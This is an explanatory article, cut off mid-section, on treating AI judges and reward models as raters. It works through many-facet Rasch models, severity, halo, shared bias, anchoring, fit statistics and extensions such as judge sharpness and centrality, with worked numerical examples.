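# Treating AI judges and reward models as raters: severity, halo, feature bias and the limits of panels

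## What does it mean to treat an AI judge as a rater?

An AI judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to evaluate a piece of work. Researchers and companies use such judges to rank AI systems, mark essays, label data and steer the training of new models. Two people marking the same essay can give it different scores, and researchers in performance assessment have studied the habits of human markers, whom they call raters, for about a century. Treating an AI judge as a rater means using their methods to separate what each score shows about the work from what it shows about the judge.

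### Judges, reward models and panels

Here, "answer" means any work under evaluation, such as a student's essay, a summary of a news article or another model's reply to a question. The judge's prompt usually includes a rubric, a written guide to what earns a high or a low score, often with separate criteria such as coherence and accuracy. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists scores, rankings, labels and preferences between two answers among the outputs people ask for. AI judges appeal largely because they are cheap and fast, but early evidence also suggested that their judgments were decent. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

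A reward model also scores answers, but it learns to do so from examples and needs no rubric. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into one number. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person, or sometimes another model, preferred one to the other, and the training pushes the preferred answer's score above its rival's. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

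P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores of 3 and 2 therefore predict that people will choose A about 73% of the time, as do scores of 103 and 102. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the absolute value of a reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own.

A panel is a group of judges whose scores or votes on the same answers are combined. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of diverse models instead of a single judge, and the idea has caught on. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public-law exams, three judges from three developers grade each essay independently. The final score is the median of the three, which limits the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which sets out the rules for a leaderboard of AI models, uses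 the word "panel" more loosely. It names panels of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for one of its tests of office work, to reduce bias toward answers from a judge's own model family. But only one judge from the panel decides each comparison, so the judges' habits mix only across the many comparisons behind a model's rating.

Leaderboards are perhaps the most visible use of these scores, and they have been moving toward panels. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version of GDPval-AA, a test in which models produce documents and spreadsheets, with Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge. Artificial Analysis now uses a panel instead. In education, AI judges mark student essays. A less familiar use is data labelling. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a reward model to score both the preferred and the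 rejected answer in each pair of several training datasets, to check the data's quality.

Finally, when scores are used in training, the model learns to increase them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that, of 49 healthcare studies, 37 used AI judges only for evaluation, 9 built them into systems of several interacting models, and 3 used their scores for training. Training was the rarest use, but a judge's tendencies may have the widest effect there, because an error in the score changes what the next system learns to do, not just where a system ranks on a leaderboard.

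### The rater's part in a score

Essays and speeches can't be marked by machine from an answer key, as multiple-choice tests can, so a rater has to score them. Specialists call this rater-mediated assessment. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, argues that raters construct an evaluation, drawing on their professional experience, their expectations and their own reading of the scale, rather than passively converting quality into a number.

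A score reflects the performance, the task and the marker. Suppose two students write equally good essays, one on an easy topic for a lenient marker and the other on a hard topic for a strict one. They might receive 8 and 5, and the scores alone would not show that the essays were equally good.

An AI judge has no professional experience in this sense, but the argument holds as long as judges differ over the same answers in ways that repeat. The same statistics can describe these differences whether they come from a marker's schooling or a model's training data.

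Rater effects are the patterns of error that individual raters contribute to scores. Eckes lists severity, central tendency, halo and differential rater functioning among the best documented. Myford and Wolfe (2003) add inconsistency, which they call randomness, in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) describe drift in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*. The examples below are fictional.

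| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (opposite: leniency) | The rater scores lower than other raters, or than a reference, on the same answers | One judge gives about 5 wherever the rest of the panel gives 7 |
| Central tendency | The rater's scores crowd around the middle of the scale | On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge gives 3 to the best essay and to the worst |
| Halo | Scores on different criteria resemble each other more than the answer's real qualities warrant | A fluent summary with a false date gets 5 for fluency and 5 for accuracy |
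| Inconsistency | The rater's scores vary without any pattern that the answers explain | The same essay gets 4, then 8, then 5 |
| Differential rater functioning | The rater's severity changes with the kind of answer, the criterion or the condition of rating | A judge is strict with stories and lenient with reports |
| Drift over time | The rater's severity or other habits change as time passes | A marker grows stricter between Monday's essays and Friday's |

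According to Eckes, severity is widely considered the most pervasive and harmful of these effects. It is also the easiest to picture, since it moves all of a rater's scores in one direction. Halo is easier to misdiagnose, because an excellent essay deserves high marks on every criterion. Similar sub-scores are evidence of halo only if they are more similar than they should be.

Training does not remove differential functioning in human raters. Eckes found that raters for TestDaF, a test of German for foreign students, were substantially less consistent across scoring criteria than across examinees, although as a group they showed no gender bias. Some kinds of drift are also hard to detect. In simulated data, Wolfe and colleagues could identify raters whose use of the extreme scores changed over time when the change was moderate or larger. They had a better than even chance of detecting practice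 and fatigue effects only when those effects were very large.

### A century of rater research

Most of this vocabulary is old. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace halo to Thorndike's 1920 research on the tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior. Kneeland seems to have coined "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. Guilford made the most systematic attempt to define and quantify these errors in his 1954 textbook, *Psychometric Methods*.

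By 1980, researchers were using the same words for different things. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than twenty articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four ways of calculating halo and three of calculating severity. The most common index of severity compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale, which makes sense only if average performance is at the midpoint. When police sergeants rated their subordinates on two different forms, the form that did better depended on the index of severity.

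Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, published in 1989, estimates the quality of each performance and the severity of each rater together, on one scale. Engelhard applied it to the marking of written composition in 1994. The fullest catalogue of rater effects is a two-part paper by Myford and Wolfe, published in 2003 and 2004. In the first part, they review about 75 years of research on how to define, measure and reduce each effect, and explain how to use the Rasch model to study five of them: severity, central tendency, randomness, halo and differential severity.

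### Why correlation cannot reveal severity

People who validate an AI judge tend to ask a narrower question. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical workflow, which ends by correlating the judge's scores with a reference, often human scores. A high correlation is a good sign, but it doesn't measure the judge's severity. Here are invented scores from two judges for the same five answers, on a scale of 1 to 10.

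| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | A's distance from A's mean | B's distance from B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | | |

Judge B scores every answer two points lower than Judge A. Pearson's correlation, the usual statistic, uses only the distance of each score from that judge's own mean, shown in the last two columns. Subtracting the means removes the two-point gap, so the two columns are identical and the correlation is exactly 1. A rank correlation would also be 1, because both judges put the answers in the same order.

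If one judge marks every answer and only their order matters, the gap is harmless. But if the pass mark is 6, Judge A passes four answers and Judge B passes two. The gap can also change the order when different judges mark different answers. Both judges think answer 3 is better than answer 4, but if B gives answer 3 a 5 and A gives answer 4 a 6, answer 4 ranks higher.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested twelve AI judges that had similar correlations with human scores, but whose average scores differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, part of the documentation for Facets, a program that fits many-facet Rasch models, treats whether raters agree about which performances are better as a separate question from whether they are equally severe.

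The five-answer table shows that the judges differ, but not whether Judge B is too harsh, Judge A is too generous, or both are wrong. Eckes distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares raters with each other, from an external one, which compares them with scores we have independent reason to trust, such as marks that a group of experts has agreed on. If both judges gave answer 1 two extra points just for being long, their scores would still correlate perfectly, and nobody could detect the mistake from the ten scores alone.

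### From human raters to AI panels

Ideally, Saal and colleagues wrote, every rater would score every person on every criterion, but this is seldom feasible outside a laboratory. Human raters are too expensive and tire too quickly. AI judges can rate everything repeatedly. Sunkavalli had all twelve judges score the same 977 Brazilian essays three times each, with no missing scores, in a study that cost about $460 in fees. With data this complete, the judges' average scores ranked them by severity in the same order as the Rasch model did.

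The drawback is that a provider can replace an AI judge overnight. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through the study, and severity shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. When a human examiner's severity drifts, the examiner is usually still the same person, but a judge behind a commercial service may become a different rater while keeping its name. An estimate of its severity therefore needs a date and a version.

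Treating a panel of AI judges as a panel of raters raises two questions. The first is what a rater model can extract from the panel's scores beyond what agreement statistics already show. The second is what happens to the judges' biases when someone combines the scores. Rugg, who studied ratings of Army personnel, concluded in 1922 that averaging several judgments makes ratings more accurate. But Saal and colleagues cite an old objection from Wherry that raters may agree because they share a bias and not because they are right. Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions, but it does not reduce an error that every judge makes.

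## How does the many-facet Rasch model separate a judge's severity from an answer's quality?

The many-facet Rasch model separates a judge's severity from an answer's quality by comparing scores across judges and answers. When several judges score the same answers, a consistent gap between their scores must come from the judges. When one judge scores several answers, a gap must come from the answers or from chance. The model combines these comparisons in one equation, but it can't measure how strict the panel is as a whole.

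### From test questions to judges

The model grew out of a simpler one for ordinary tests. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch described a person's chance of getting a question right with only two numbers, the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(P(right) / P(wrong)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. If ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. A person whose ability is one logit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with the question in place of the rival answer.

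Ratings need two additions. First, a rating scale has more than two categories, so the model applies the formula to each step between neighbouring scores, such as from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. Each step has its own threshold. Second, somebody has to award the score. Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, a dissertation at the University of Chicago, extended the model to cover judges:

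log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

Here P_k is the probability that a judge gives an answer the score k on a criterion. A strict judge, a hard criterion and a high threshold each lower the odds of the higher score. The "facets" in the model's name are the answers, criteria and judges.

Researchers now fit the same equation to AI judges. Cong and colleagues applied it to 17 language models that scored news summaries. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied it to nine models that labelled social media comments for signs of hate speech. In that study, a comment's hatefulness takes the place of an answer's quality, and a more severe rater is less likely to call the same comment hateful.

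The right side of the equation contains only additions and subtractions, so a judge who is one logit stricter than another is one logit stricter on every answer and every criterion. Real judges may not be this consistent, which is why the model comes with tests of fit.

### A worked example

Suppose a scale has the scores 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds at −1 and +1. An answer has a quality of 1, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds at the two steps are:

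score 1 against score 0: 1 − 0 − (−0.5) − (−1) = 2.5

score 2 against score 1: 1 − 0 − (−0.5) − 1 = 0.5

To turn these into probabilities, we give score 0 a weight of 1. Score 1 has a weight of e^2.5, or about 12.18, and score 2 has a weight of e^(2.5 + 0.5), or about 20.09. Dividing each weight by their total, 33.27, gives the probabilities. For a strict judge with a severity of +1, the weights are 1, 2.72 and 1.

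| | Lenient judge (severity −0.5) | Strict judge (severity +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of 1 against 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Log-odds of 2 against 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Probability of score 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Probability of score 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Probability of score 2 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Expected score | 1.57 | 1.00 |

The expected score is the average that the judge would give to many answers like this one. The two judges are 1.5 logits apart in severity, which makes their expected scores for this answer differ by 0.57 points. For an excellent answer with a quality of 4, the expected scores would be 1.97 and 1.88, a difference of 0.09 points, because both are close to the top of the scale. Adding 0.57 points to all of the strict judge's scores would therefore overcorrect the scores of excellent answers. The gap in logits is the same for both answers, so the model corrects for severity in logits.

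The model can then convert the result back into points as a fair average, which is the score it predicts a judge of average severity would give. With average severity set at 0, this answer's fair average is about 1.40, whichever judge scored it.

### How scores reveal severity

Subtracting the strict judge's equation from the lenient judge's, for the same answer and step, cancels the quality, criterion difficulty and threshold terms and leaves the 1.5-logit difference in the judges' severity.

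Nobody observes log-odds directly, but the cancellation also works with actual scores. Take two judges, A and B, who each pass or fail the same set of answers. Answers that both pass or both fail carry no information about which judge is stricter. The disputed answers do. If the judges decide independently, then for any given answer, the chance that only A passes it, divided by the chance that only B passes it, is:

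e^(quality − severity of A) / e^(quality − severity of B) = e^(severity of B − severity of A)

If judge A passes 60 answers that judge B fails, and B passes 20 that A fails, the ratio is 3, and B is stricter by log 3, or about 1.1 logits. This result doesn't depend on how good the answers were. Rasch researchers call this property invariance, or specific objectivity. Eckes's chapter in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) describes it as the most important advantage of Rasch models over related ones.

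With more judges and more categories, software looks for the values that make the observed scores most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. Joint maximum likelihood estimates every quality, severity, difficulty and threshold together. If a judge's total is lower than the current estimates predict, the program raises that judge's severity, and it repeats such adjustments until the observed and predicted totals match. Linacre's program, Facets, uses this method. Marginal maximum likelihood instead assumes that the qualities follow a distribution, usually a bell curve. It averages over that distribution to estimate the severities, difficulties and thresholds, then estimates each answer's quality.

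The choice of method matters most for small panels. In joint estimation, each new answer adds another unknown quality to estimate, so adding answers doesn't remove the error. In the example with 60 and 20 disputed answers, joint estimation would place each disputed answer halfway between the two judges and estimate the gap at 2.2 logits, twice the correct figure. The error shrinks as each answer receives more ratings, and the Council of Europe chapter notes that some researchers consider the differences between methods negligible for many practical purposes. That view is safer to rely on with 68 scores for each summary, as Cong and colleagues had, than with three judges and one criterion.

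A separate problem arises when every judge gives an answer the top score. Raising the answer's estimated quality always makes those scores more probable, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. Cong and colleagues kept such estimates finite by adding a mild penalty on extreme values.

Adjusting for judges' severity can remove a large difference in raw scores. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, analysed an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for study under a microscope. Fifteen judges rated 287 candidates on 15 tasks, with three judges sharing the work on each candidate. One candidate had a raw total of 25 out of 45 and another had 33. After the model adjusted for the severity of each candidate's judges, their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 logits. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the first candidate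 was better, but they give no reason to treat the two differently. A pass mark of 30 on the raw totals would have failed the first and passed the second.

### Why judges need answers in common

The comparison fails when two groups of judges share no answers. Suppose judges A and B score answers 1 to 100 and average 7, while judges C and D score answers 101 to 200 and average 5. C and D may be stricter, or their answers may be worse. The model fits both explanations equally well because adding one logit to the severities of C and D, and one logit to the quality of every answer they scored, changes none of the predicted probabilities.

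Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page of the Facets manual, warns that the program then reports one of infinitely many solutions, all equally likely. Comparisons within each group are still valid, but the relationship between the groups is unknown. The standard errors and fit statistics don't reveal the problem, so Facets checks for it separately.

The model can compare judges A and C even if they share no answers, provided each shares some with judge B. The Council of Europe chapter gives an example with four raters and ten examinees, in which nine examinees have one rater each and the tenth has all four. This puts all four raters on one scale with 13 pairings of rater and examinee, compared with 40 if every rater scored every examinee. A plan with more ratings fails if two raters cover one set of examinees and the other two cover a separate set, because no examinee links the two pairs.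 *Judging Plans and Facets* uses essays from the Advanced Placement examinations for American school students to make the same point, that a thinner network gives less precise estimates but works as long as the overlap remains.

Raters in a real examination can accidentally end up in separate groups that share no essays. In the TestDaF data that the Council of Europe chapter analyses, two raters scored each of 307 essays, and seventeen of the raters formed three such groups. An eighteenth rater linked the groups by scoring two essays from each colleague's pile. This took little extra scoring, but a link that rests on a few essays is fragile, because if the linking rater misjudges them, the error shifts the comparison between whole groups.

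An analyst who finds separate groups after scoring has to add an assumption to compare them. In the invented example, the analyst would conclude that C and D are strict if they assumed that both sets of answers are equally good on average, or that the answers C and D scored are worse if they assumed that both pairs of judges are equally strict. The first assumption is reasonable if the answers were assigned at random. Winsteps recommends trying more than one approach. With AI judges, it is usually easier to avoid the problem by having every judge score a common set of answers.

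Even if every judge scores every answer on every criterion, the scores may not show how far apart two groups of answers are in quality. This happens when half the answers get only scores in the upper half of the scale and the rest get only scores in the lower half.

### What ratings alone cannot show

The problem with separate groups also affects the panel as a whole. Add any number c to every severity and to every quality:

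(quality + c) − criterion difficulty − (severity + c) − threshold_k = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

Adding the same constant to every answer's quality and every judge's severity leaves every rating probability unchanged, so no set of ratings can determine the scale's zero point. Analysts choose it by convention, usually by setting the judges' average severity to zero. A judge with a severity of 0.5 is then half a logit stricter than this panel's average, and the same judge could have a severity of −0.5 in a stricter panel.

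Anchors can fix the origin. An anchor is an answer with a trusted outside score, which the analyst holds constant while estimating everything else, so it is no longer possible to add c to every quality. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model with and without anchors. Without anchors, the AI ratings showed only how severe the nine models were relative to one another. For the anchored fit, they fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at values estimated from human ratings. All nine models were then less severe than the median human rater, meaning that they called comments hateful more readily. This doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because the comparison depends on the accuracy of the anchors.

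A constant shift at least leaves the ranking of answers intact. A shared bias can be worse, because it can differ from one answer to the next. Suppose every judge gives long answers the same undeserved bonus. The equation becomes:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = (quality + shared bias) − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

The ratings depend only on the sum in brackets, and the model estimates that sum as the answer's quality. Suppose a long answer has a true quality of 1.0 logits, a short one has 1.2, and every judge adds 0.5 logits to the long one for its length. The model will estimate 1.5 for the long answer and 1.2 for the short one, which reverses their true order even though the severities are correct and the fit is perfect. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

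The many-facet Rasch model can detect differences in bias between judges, but it can't identify the bias they share without outside assumptions or evidence. If one judge adds 0.2 logits for length and another adds 0.8, interaction terms can reveal the difference of 0.6 but not the average bonus of 0.5. Likewise, if every judge is too generous about fluency, fluency appears to be an easy criterion.

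Two raters can agree closely and both be severe, as happened with raters 13 and 16 in a TestDaF study. They gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both scored, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84, which made them one of the best pairs in the group by the usual standards. But the model, which could compare them with 16 other raters, estimated that they were the two most severe of all. One examinee scored by both received an average that rounded to level 4, while the fair average rounded to level 5. If these two had been the whole panel, their severities would have averaged zero, and the model could not have shown that both were severe. The Council of Europe chapter calls this combination of high agreement and low accuracy the "agreement–accuracy paradox". It recommends benchmark ratings or anchoring when a whole group may be too harsh or too lenient.

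### Standard errors and separation reliability

Every estimate comes with a standard error, which indicates how far it might be off by chance. For a judge's severity, the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the summed variances of that judge's scores. In the worked example, the strict judge's score has a variance of 0.42, so the variances of 100 such scores would sum to 42 and the standard error would be 1/√42, or about 0.15 logits.

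This is why panels can measure judges more precisely than answers. In the TestDaF data, the busiest rater gave 204 scores, and the standard error of that rater's severity was 0.15. Each examinee in the chapter's illustrative list had only six scores, and the standard errors of their proficiency were around 0.8. A 95% interval for such an examinee is more than three logits wide.

Separation reliability summarises the precision of a whole facet. It is the share of the variance in the estimates that is not due to estimation error:

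separation reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

If the estimates have a variance of 1.0 and the average squared standard error is 0.2, the reliability is 0.8. A high value for answers is good because it means the panel can tell them apart, while a high value for judges means their severities really differ. The TestDaF raters had a value of 0.98 despite extensive training. Traditional measures of reliability between raters, by contrast, are high when raters resemble each other.

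High separation reliability for answers doesn't show that AI judges are measuring the same thing as humans. In the study by Cong and colleagues, separation reliability for the summaries was higher with AI judges (0.948) than with eight human raters (0.859), partly because each summary had more AI scores. But the correlation between the AI and human estimates of quality was only 0.37. Between the seven largest AI judges and the three expert humans, it was 0.69. A bias that judges share can even raise separation reliability, because the formula counts the differences it creates between answers as real differences in quality.

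Accurate standard errors also require the judges to work independently. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater in the model as an independent expert, not a "scoring machine". If judges copy each other, or make the same mistakes for other reasons, their scores contain less information than the model assumes, and the standard errors come out too small.

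### Infit and outfit

The fitted model gives an expected score for every combination of judge, answer and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one. Since some scores vary more than others, analysts divide the residual by its standard deviation under the model.

Suppose the lenient judge in the worked example scores the answer 0. The expected score was 1.57, so the residual is −1.57. Dividing by its standard deviation, 0.55, gives a standardised residual of about −2.9. The same 0 from the strict judge has a standardised residual of only −1.5, because a low score from that judge is less surprising.

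Two statistics summarise a judge's residuals. Outfit is the average of the squared standardised residuals and has an expected value of 1 under the model. A single very unexpected score can raise it sharply. The lenient judge's 0, for example, would add 8.1 to the sum being averaged. Infit divides the sum of the squared raw residuals by the sum of their expected variances. This gives more weight to scores that were hard to predict, which makes infit better at detecting a steady pattern of irregular scoring.

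Both statistics have an expected value of 1. Higher values mean a judge is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean the judge is too predictable. Central tendency and halo can both produce low values. Linacre's rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other researchers prefer a range of about 0.7 to 1.3. Most of the TestDaF raters were within the narrower range even though their severities were more than four logits apart, which shows that a judge can be very strict and still fit the model well.

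Fit is also relative to the panel. The expected scores come from the panel's own ratings, so a judge that disagrees with everyone else for a good reason can look erratic. If nine judges overlooked false dates and a tenth caught them, the tenth judge's scores would be unexpectedly low on some answers, and its infit and outfit would rise. An analyst who automatically removed misfitting judges might remove the only accurate one, so it helps to read the answers with the largest residuals before removing a judge.

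### Should the data fit the model, or the model fit the data?

Researchers disagree about what to do when the model fits the data poorly. In most of statistics, analysts look for a better model. Sachdeva and Boudol set out the position typical of the Rasch tradition, that the data should fit the model and that a poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the quality being measured.

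The argument for this position relies on the cancellation that separates severity from quality. Suppose judge A distinguishes sharply between good and bad answers, while judge B barely does. A more flexible model could give each judge a sensitivity, which multiplies the difference between quality and severity. But when the sensitivities differ, subtracting one judge's equation from the other's no longer removes quality. A may be stricter than B on poor answers and more lenient on good ones, in which case neither judge is stricter in general. Rasch researchers take this as a reason to repair the assessment.

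On a well-functioning scale, each threshold is higher than the one before. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the AI raters' thresholds were out of order on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so "strongly agree" didn't reliably mark a more hateful comment than "agree". The raters still agreed fairly well with each other on the violence question, so an agreement statistic alone would not have exposed the fault. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend merging the categories that don't work, as the creators of the original human dataset did for the genocide question.

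The opposing view is that judges use scales differently, and that a model should describe them as they are. Linacre and colleagues, who founded the many-facet model, went some way toward this view. They first assumed that all 15 judges of the histotechnology examination used the rating scale in the same way, and then let each judge have their own thresholds. The estimated severity of the strictest judge rose from 0.51 to 0.90 logits, and the judge who had been third strictest now ranked below at least four others in severity. A severity estimate therefore depends partly on what the analyst assumes about the scale.

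Statistical tests of fit can't settle the matter either. The Council of Europe chapter points out that every model is an idealisation, and that a large enough sample will show any of them to be false. AI judges can produce a sample that large in an afternoon, so it is more useful to ask how large the misfit is and where it comes from.

For AI panels, the choice between the Rasch approach and a richer model probably depends on whether the scores have already been collected. The Rasch approach is attractive while the panel is still being designed, because it is easy to rewrite a rubric or replace a judge at that stage. Once the scores are in, a richer model may be the only way to describe them properly.

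Misfit can also be a finding in itself. Cong and colleagues used the average size of the residuals to identify summaries whose scores stayed far from the model's predictions after it had accounted for quality, severity and criterion. The human and AI panels had trouble with largely different cases, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The AI judges had particular trouble checking whether a summary was consistent with its source. Allowing each judge in the model to be stricter on some criteria than on others raised the correlation only to 0.12, so differences of that kind did not explain the mismatch.

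## Which rater models go beyond severity?

The basic many-facet Rasch model describes each judge with one number, severity. This is enough if all judges respond equally strongly to differences in quality, use the score categories the same way, judge independently and stay the same over time. AI judges may break any of these assumptions, and researchers have developed a model for each case. These models describe judges more realistically but have more unknowns to estimate, so they need more ratings or a more careful design.

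### Judges that differ in sharpness

A sharp judge gives clearly different scores to answers of different quality, while a blunt judge's scores depend more on chance. Uto and Ueno (2020), in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, add a sharpness parameter, usually called discrimination, for each judge and each task. With criteria in place of their tasks, the model is:

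log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = judge's sharpness × criterion's sharpness × (quality − criterion difficulty − severity − judge's threshold_k)

Suppose two judges score answers from 0 to 2 on one criterion, which has a difficulty of 0 and a sharpness of 1. Both judges have a severity of 0 and thresholds at −1 and +1, but the sharp judge has a sharpness of 2 and the blunt judge 0.5. The sharp judge's expected score is 1.88 for an answer with a quality of 2 and 0.12 for an answer with a quality of −2. The blunt judge's expected scores for the same answers are 1.50 and 0.50. The blunt judge therefore looks strict on the good answer and lenient on the poor one, although the two judges are equally severe.

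When estimating quality, the model gives sharper judges more influence by multiplying each judge's score by that judge's sharpness, so the first judge here counts four times as much as the second. This helps when blunt judges are merely noisy. But the model estimates sharpness from how closely a judge's scores follow the rest of the panel's. If most judges reward length, a judge that ignores length may look blunt and lose influence.

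Uto and Ueno simulated ten raters who each marked 30 examinees on five tasks, then replaced half the scores from six of the raters with random ones. Adding sharpness parameters to the model raised the correlation between estimated and true ability from 0.965 to 0.983. They also recruited ten students to mark real essays. The model identified the students who were told to be strict or lenient. Three others had only 15 seconds to read each essay, but their scores were not especially inconsistent.

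Sharpness takes more data to estimate than severity. In simulations with 5 raters, 30 examinees and 3 tasks, the typical error was 0.09 for severity and 0.39 for sharpness. With 100 examinees and 5 tasks, the error for severity barely changed, at 0.08, while the error for sharpness fell to 0.13.

### The graded response model and prompt wording

The graded response model also has a sharpness parameter, but it describes the chance of reaching a given score or higher:

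P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sharpness × (quality − threshold_k)))

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied this model to seven AI judges from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Each judge scored the same material with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own sharpness and thresholds, so the study measured how stable one judge is when its prompt changes slightly, not how the members of a panel differ.

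Choi and colleagues tested each judge for prompt consistency and reliability. They counted a judge as consistent if the spread in estimated quality among answers with the same score changed by less than 10% across the four prompts. They counted it as reliable if at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflected real differences rather than estimation error. No judge passed both tests on every criterion.

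The image results show why neither test can replace outside evidence. When the judges scored AI-generated or edited images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. The judges scored consistently, but apparently didn't measure what people see. The reliability figures may also be too high, because the model treats scores from four nearly identical prompts as independent evidence.

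Reliability also depended on the number of score categories. When the judges rated how natural a dialogue sounded, reliability was 0.57–0.87 on a 3-point scale and 0.91–0.95 on a 5-point scale. A 7-point scale did not consistently improve it further.

### Judges that use the scale differently

A judge can be neither strict nor blunt and still avoid the ends of the scale. To capture this, Linacre's second version of the many-facet model gives each judge their own thresholds:

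log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − judge's threshold_k

Suppose one judge has thresholds at −1 and +1 and another has them at −3 and +3. An answer with a quality of 2 has a 72% chance of getting the top score from the first judge and a 27% chance from the second. The model represents central tendency as a wide middle category, like the second judge's. This differs from bluntness. For an answer of middling quality, the second judge gives the middle score 91% of the time, compared with 45% for the blunt judge from the earlier example.

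Judges can differ more in their thresholds than in their overall severity. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* estimated average severities ranging from −0.29 to 0.13 for five raters of a clinical examination, but their thresholds for the top score ranged from 1.03 to 2.28. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* (2026) found that such differences affected who passed, and that ignoring them also biased the estimates of overall severity.

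Separate thresholds are expensive. On a 5-point scale they add three unknowns for each judge, and on a 10-point scale they add eight. The analyst also can't estimate a threshold for a score that a judge never gives. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, used a cheaper model with a single centrality weight for each rater:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − centrality × threshold_k

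A weight of 1 gives the basic model, and the judge with thresholds at −3 and +3 has a weight of 3. In two studies of writing assessment, centrality correlated at most moderately with severity, so it was a separate tendency. It also changed the rank order of examinees. Eckes and Jin also cite simulations in which ignoring centrality biased the estimates, while including it when it was not needed did little harm.

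An analyst who has fitted the basic model can look for central tendency in the model's residuals. A judge with this habit scores good answers lower than expected and poor answers higher, so its residuals correlate negatively with the expected scores. In a simulation that Eckes and Jin describe, this correlation detected central tendency better than infit, which is also sensitive to halo and randomness.

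All of these models assume that more of the measured quality earns a higher score. Wang and Engelhard (2019), in *Exploring the Impersonal Judgments and Personal Preferences of Raters in Rater-Mediated Assessments*, instead used an "unfolding" model, in which each rater has an ideal point and gives lower scores to essays further from it in either direction. This model can describe disagreements that severity can't, such as those in earlier research on essays based on source texts, where some raters marked an essay down for borrowing too little from the sources and others for borrowing too much. An AI judge that scores medium-length answers highest would also need an unfolding model.

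### Ten ratings of one answer

If ten judges give a student's essay top marks, the essay is probably good, but we still know little about how well the student would write on another topic. The basic model nevertheless treats the ten scores as ten independent pieces of evidence about the student's ability. The same problem arises when a panel scores a few answers to measure an AI system's ability, or scores one answer on a few criteria to measure its overall quality.

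Suppose the quality of a student's essays varies around the student's ability with a variance of 0.6, and judges' scores vary around each essay's quality with a variance of 0.9. If n judges mark one essay, the error variance is 0.6 + 0.9/n, which stays above 0.6 however many judges there are. Treating the scores as independent gives (0.6 + 0.9)/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

| Judges of the one essay | Correct standard error | Standard error if the scores were independent |
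|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, solve this problem by adding a step between ability and score. The student's ability and the task's difficulty determine the probabilities of each "ideal rating", which is the score that an unbiased and perfectly consistent judge would give the essay. Each judge then produces a score that may differ from the ideal rating:

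P(score k, given the ideal rating) is proportional to e^(−(k − ideal rating − bias)² / (2 × spread²))

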